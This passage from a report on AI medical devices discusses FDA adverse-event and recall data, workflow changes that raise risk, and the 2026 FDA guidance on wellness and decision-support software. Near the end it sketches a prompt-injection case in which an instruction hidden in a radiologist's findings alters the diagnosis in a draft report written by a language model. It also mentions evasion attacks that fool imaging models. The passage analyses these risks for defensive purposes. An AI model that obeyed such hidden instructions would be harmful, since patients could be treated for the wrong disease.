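Thirty-six of the devices had a total of 489 adverse event reports, made up of 458 malfunctions, 30 injuries and one death. The other 655 devices had none. Adverse events and recalls were less common than in studies of other 510(k) devices, such as surgical equipment and implants. This is partly to be expected, because software that reads scans can't break inside a patient's body.

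These numbers are weak evidence of low risk. The FDA's database depends heavily on people choosing to report, and a missed diagnosis seldom looks like a device fault. Suppose a tool reads 100,000 scans a year, 1% of them show a disease, and the tool misses 10% of those. It then misses 100 patients a year. If someone traces one miss in 200 back to the tool and reports it, the expected number of reports is 0.5 a year, and the chance of seeing none at all is

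exp(−0.5) = 61%

The figure of over 1,460 adverse events given earlier is about three times Lin and colleagues' total. The two studies used different versions of the FDA's list and covered different periods, which may explain much of the gap. A rate of harm per patient can't be calculated from either count, because neither includes how often people used the devices.

Newer devices may be less safe than they look. Only 2.0% of those authorised from 2021 onwards had an adverse event report, compared with 7.1% of older ones, but the older devices had been on sale for longer. The share of public summaries with safety assessment results fell from 36.8% to 13.4%. Across all 691 devices, 496 summaries (71.8%) had no such results. As with security assessments, the FDA may have seen evidence that the summaries leave out, but hospitals can't use that evidence without access to it.

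The FDA's list has also grown since the study. It had 950 devices in August 2024 and 1,016 that December, and passed 1,200 in 2025.

### What recalls add

Recalls give a slightly better picture of what goes wrong, because the manufacturer has to state a reason. Lin and colleagues counted 113 recalls of 40 devices, although their discussion section gives 111 recalls of 39. Software problems caused 85 of the 113. One device accounted for 27 recalls, and its faults included underestimating a radiation dose. Other devices flipped images or brought up another patient's scan when a doctor compared two scans.

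Their classification of harm is narrow. They record no patient harm for a recall over low sensitivity that delayed diagnosis and treatment, or for another over false negative results. An evasion attack could produce these kinds of error.

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) covered 950 devices and found 182 recalls involving 60 of them. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. Both studies found that roughly 6% of devices had been recalled. Neither measured how easy the models were to fool.

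### How a moderate use becomes a high one

A hospital can turn a moderate-risk use into a high-risk one by no longer having a radiologist read the scans alongside the model. Suppose the radiologist and the model each miss 10% of cancers, and their errors are unrelated. Together they miss 1%, or 9% if an attacker raises the model's miss rate to 90%. Without the radiologist, the same attack raises missed cancers from 10% to 90%. Real radiologists give less protection than in this example because the model's answer influences them, as the mammography experiment in an earlier section showed.

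A hospital can also change what a negative result means. On a reading list, "not urgent" means that a radiologist will look at the scan later. If a busy hospital starts sending patients home on that result, the software is making a diagnosis, and a radiologist may never look at the scan. The hospital has then gone beyond the device's intended use, even though the model and its legal class haven't changed, and the manufacturer might not find out.

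Risk rises again when patients use an output on their own. In one recall, a diabetes app could record the same blood glucose reading twice. A doctor who reviews the log once a month might notice the duplicate and ignore it, but a patient deciding whether to take more insulin has less time and training, and may read the duplicate as confirming the first value.

The same recall affected 126,271 units, because one faulty version of the app had gone out to so many users. A recall of a heart-monitoring kit in the same data affected eight units. A use that carries moderate risk for one patient can become a serious public health problem if a single update or cloud service reaches everyone at once. Manufacturers can limit the harm from a faulty update by releasing it to a small group first, though that wouldn't stop an attacker who waited until everyone had the new version.

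Shared models also weaken second opinions. Drabiak describes a possible "diagnostic monoculture", in which a specialty's decisions come to reflect only the AI's recommendations. If two hospitals use the same model, a patient who goes from one to the other for a second opinion may get the same error.

### Wellness products outside FDA review

The FDA's *General Wellness* (2026), guidance issued on 6 January, leaves many wearable products outside device review. A product can estimate blood pressure, oxygen saturation or even blood glucose and still count as a wellness product if it is non-invasive and the manufacturer intends it only for wellness. It also can't guide medical treatment or replace an authorised device, and any values that resemble clinical ones need validation.

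In one example from the guidance, a wristband that reports sleep, pulse and blood pressure qualifies if the manufacturer has validated the blood pressure values. A glucose wearable with microneedles doesn't qualify because it pierces the skin. Continuous glucose monitors, ECG analysis and anything with outputs meant for deciding a drug dose remain medical devices.

In this guidance, the FDA judges whether a product is "low risk" by asking whether it is invasive, is implanted or uses a technology, such as lasers, that could hurt someone unless specific controls are applied. The FDA mentions inaccuracy as a risk of exercise trackers but accepts that risk when the maker claims nothing about disease. It also states that inclusion under the policy doesn't show that a product is safe or effective.

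This is reasonable for a healthy runner. But someone with high blood pressure might see a falsely normal value on the same wristband and stop taking their tablets. The maker didn't intend that use, but it is easy to foresee, and the risk to that person is at least moderate. The product would also have avoided the security questions the FDA asks in a device review.

Covington's *FDA Issues Revised Guidance on General Wellness Products* (2026) finds new ambiguities in the policy that may be hard to handle in practice. Gonzalez and Newberger note in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026) that the FDA issued this guidance and its new guidance on decision support without asking for public comment, which they call unusual given the size of the changes. Palmieri explains in *The Renewed EU Legal Framework for Medical AI* (2024) that medical AI in the EU still has to meet other product safety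 laws when it falls outside the AI Act's high-risk class.

### Decision support outside FDA review

The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), reissued on 29 January, sets out four criteria for the decision-support exclusion. The software must not analyse medical images or signals, must work with medical information such as records and guidelines, must support a health professional's decision, and must let that professional review the basis for its advice.

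Small differences in input or timing can change how the FDA treats software. Software that analyses a series of readings from a continuous glucose monitor is a device because the series counts as a pattern, whereas a single laboratory glucose result counts as medical information. Software that estimates a patient's risk of future heart problems can escape enforcement, but software that predicts an event within 24 hours can't. The FDA explains this time limit partly by automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated suggestions, which grows when people have to act quickly. Software advice also becomes a device function when it goes to patients instead of professionals.

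FDA rules keep most targets of evasion attacks under review, because software that interprets X-rays, ECGs or glucose patterns still counts as a device. The rules give less protection against prompt injection. The FDA doesn't intend to enforce device requirements for software that turns a radiologist's written findings into a draft report with a specific diagnosis, provided a professional reviews and finalises it. A language model could write that draft, and an instruction hidden in the findings could change the diagnosis it suggests.

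According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the revision isn't a fundamental deregulatory shift, since many existing policies remain. That may do little to protect a hospital that assumes software is low risk because it isn't classified as a device. Drafting a radiology report is a moderate-risk use if the radiologist compares the draft with the scan and their own findings. If the radiologist signs it unread, a patient could be treated for the wrong disease.
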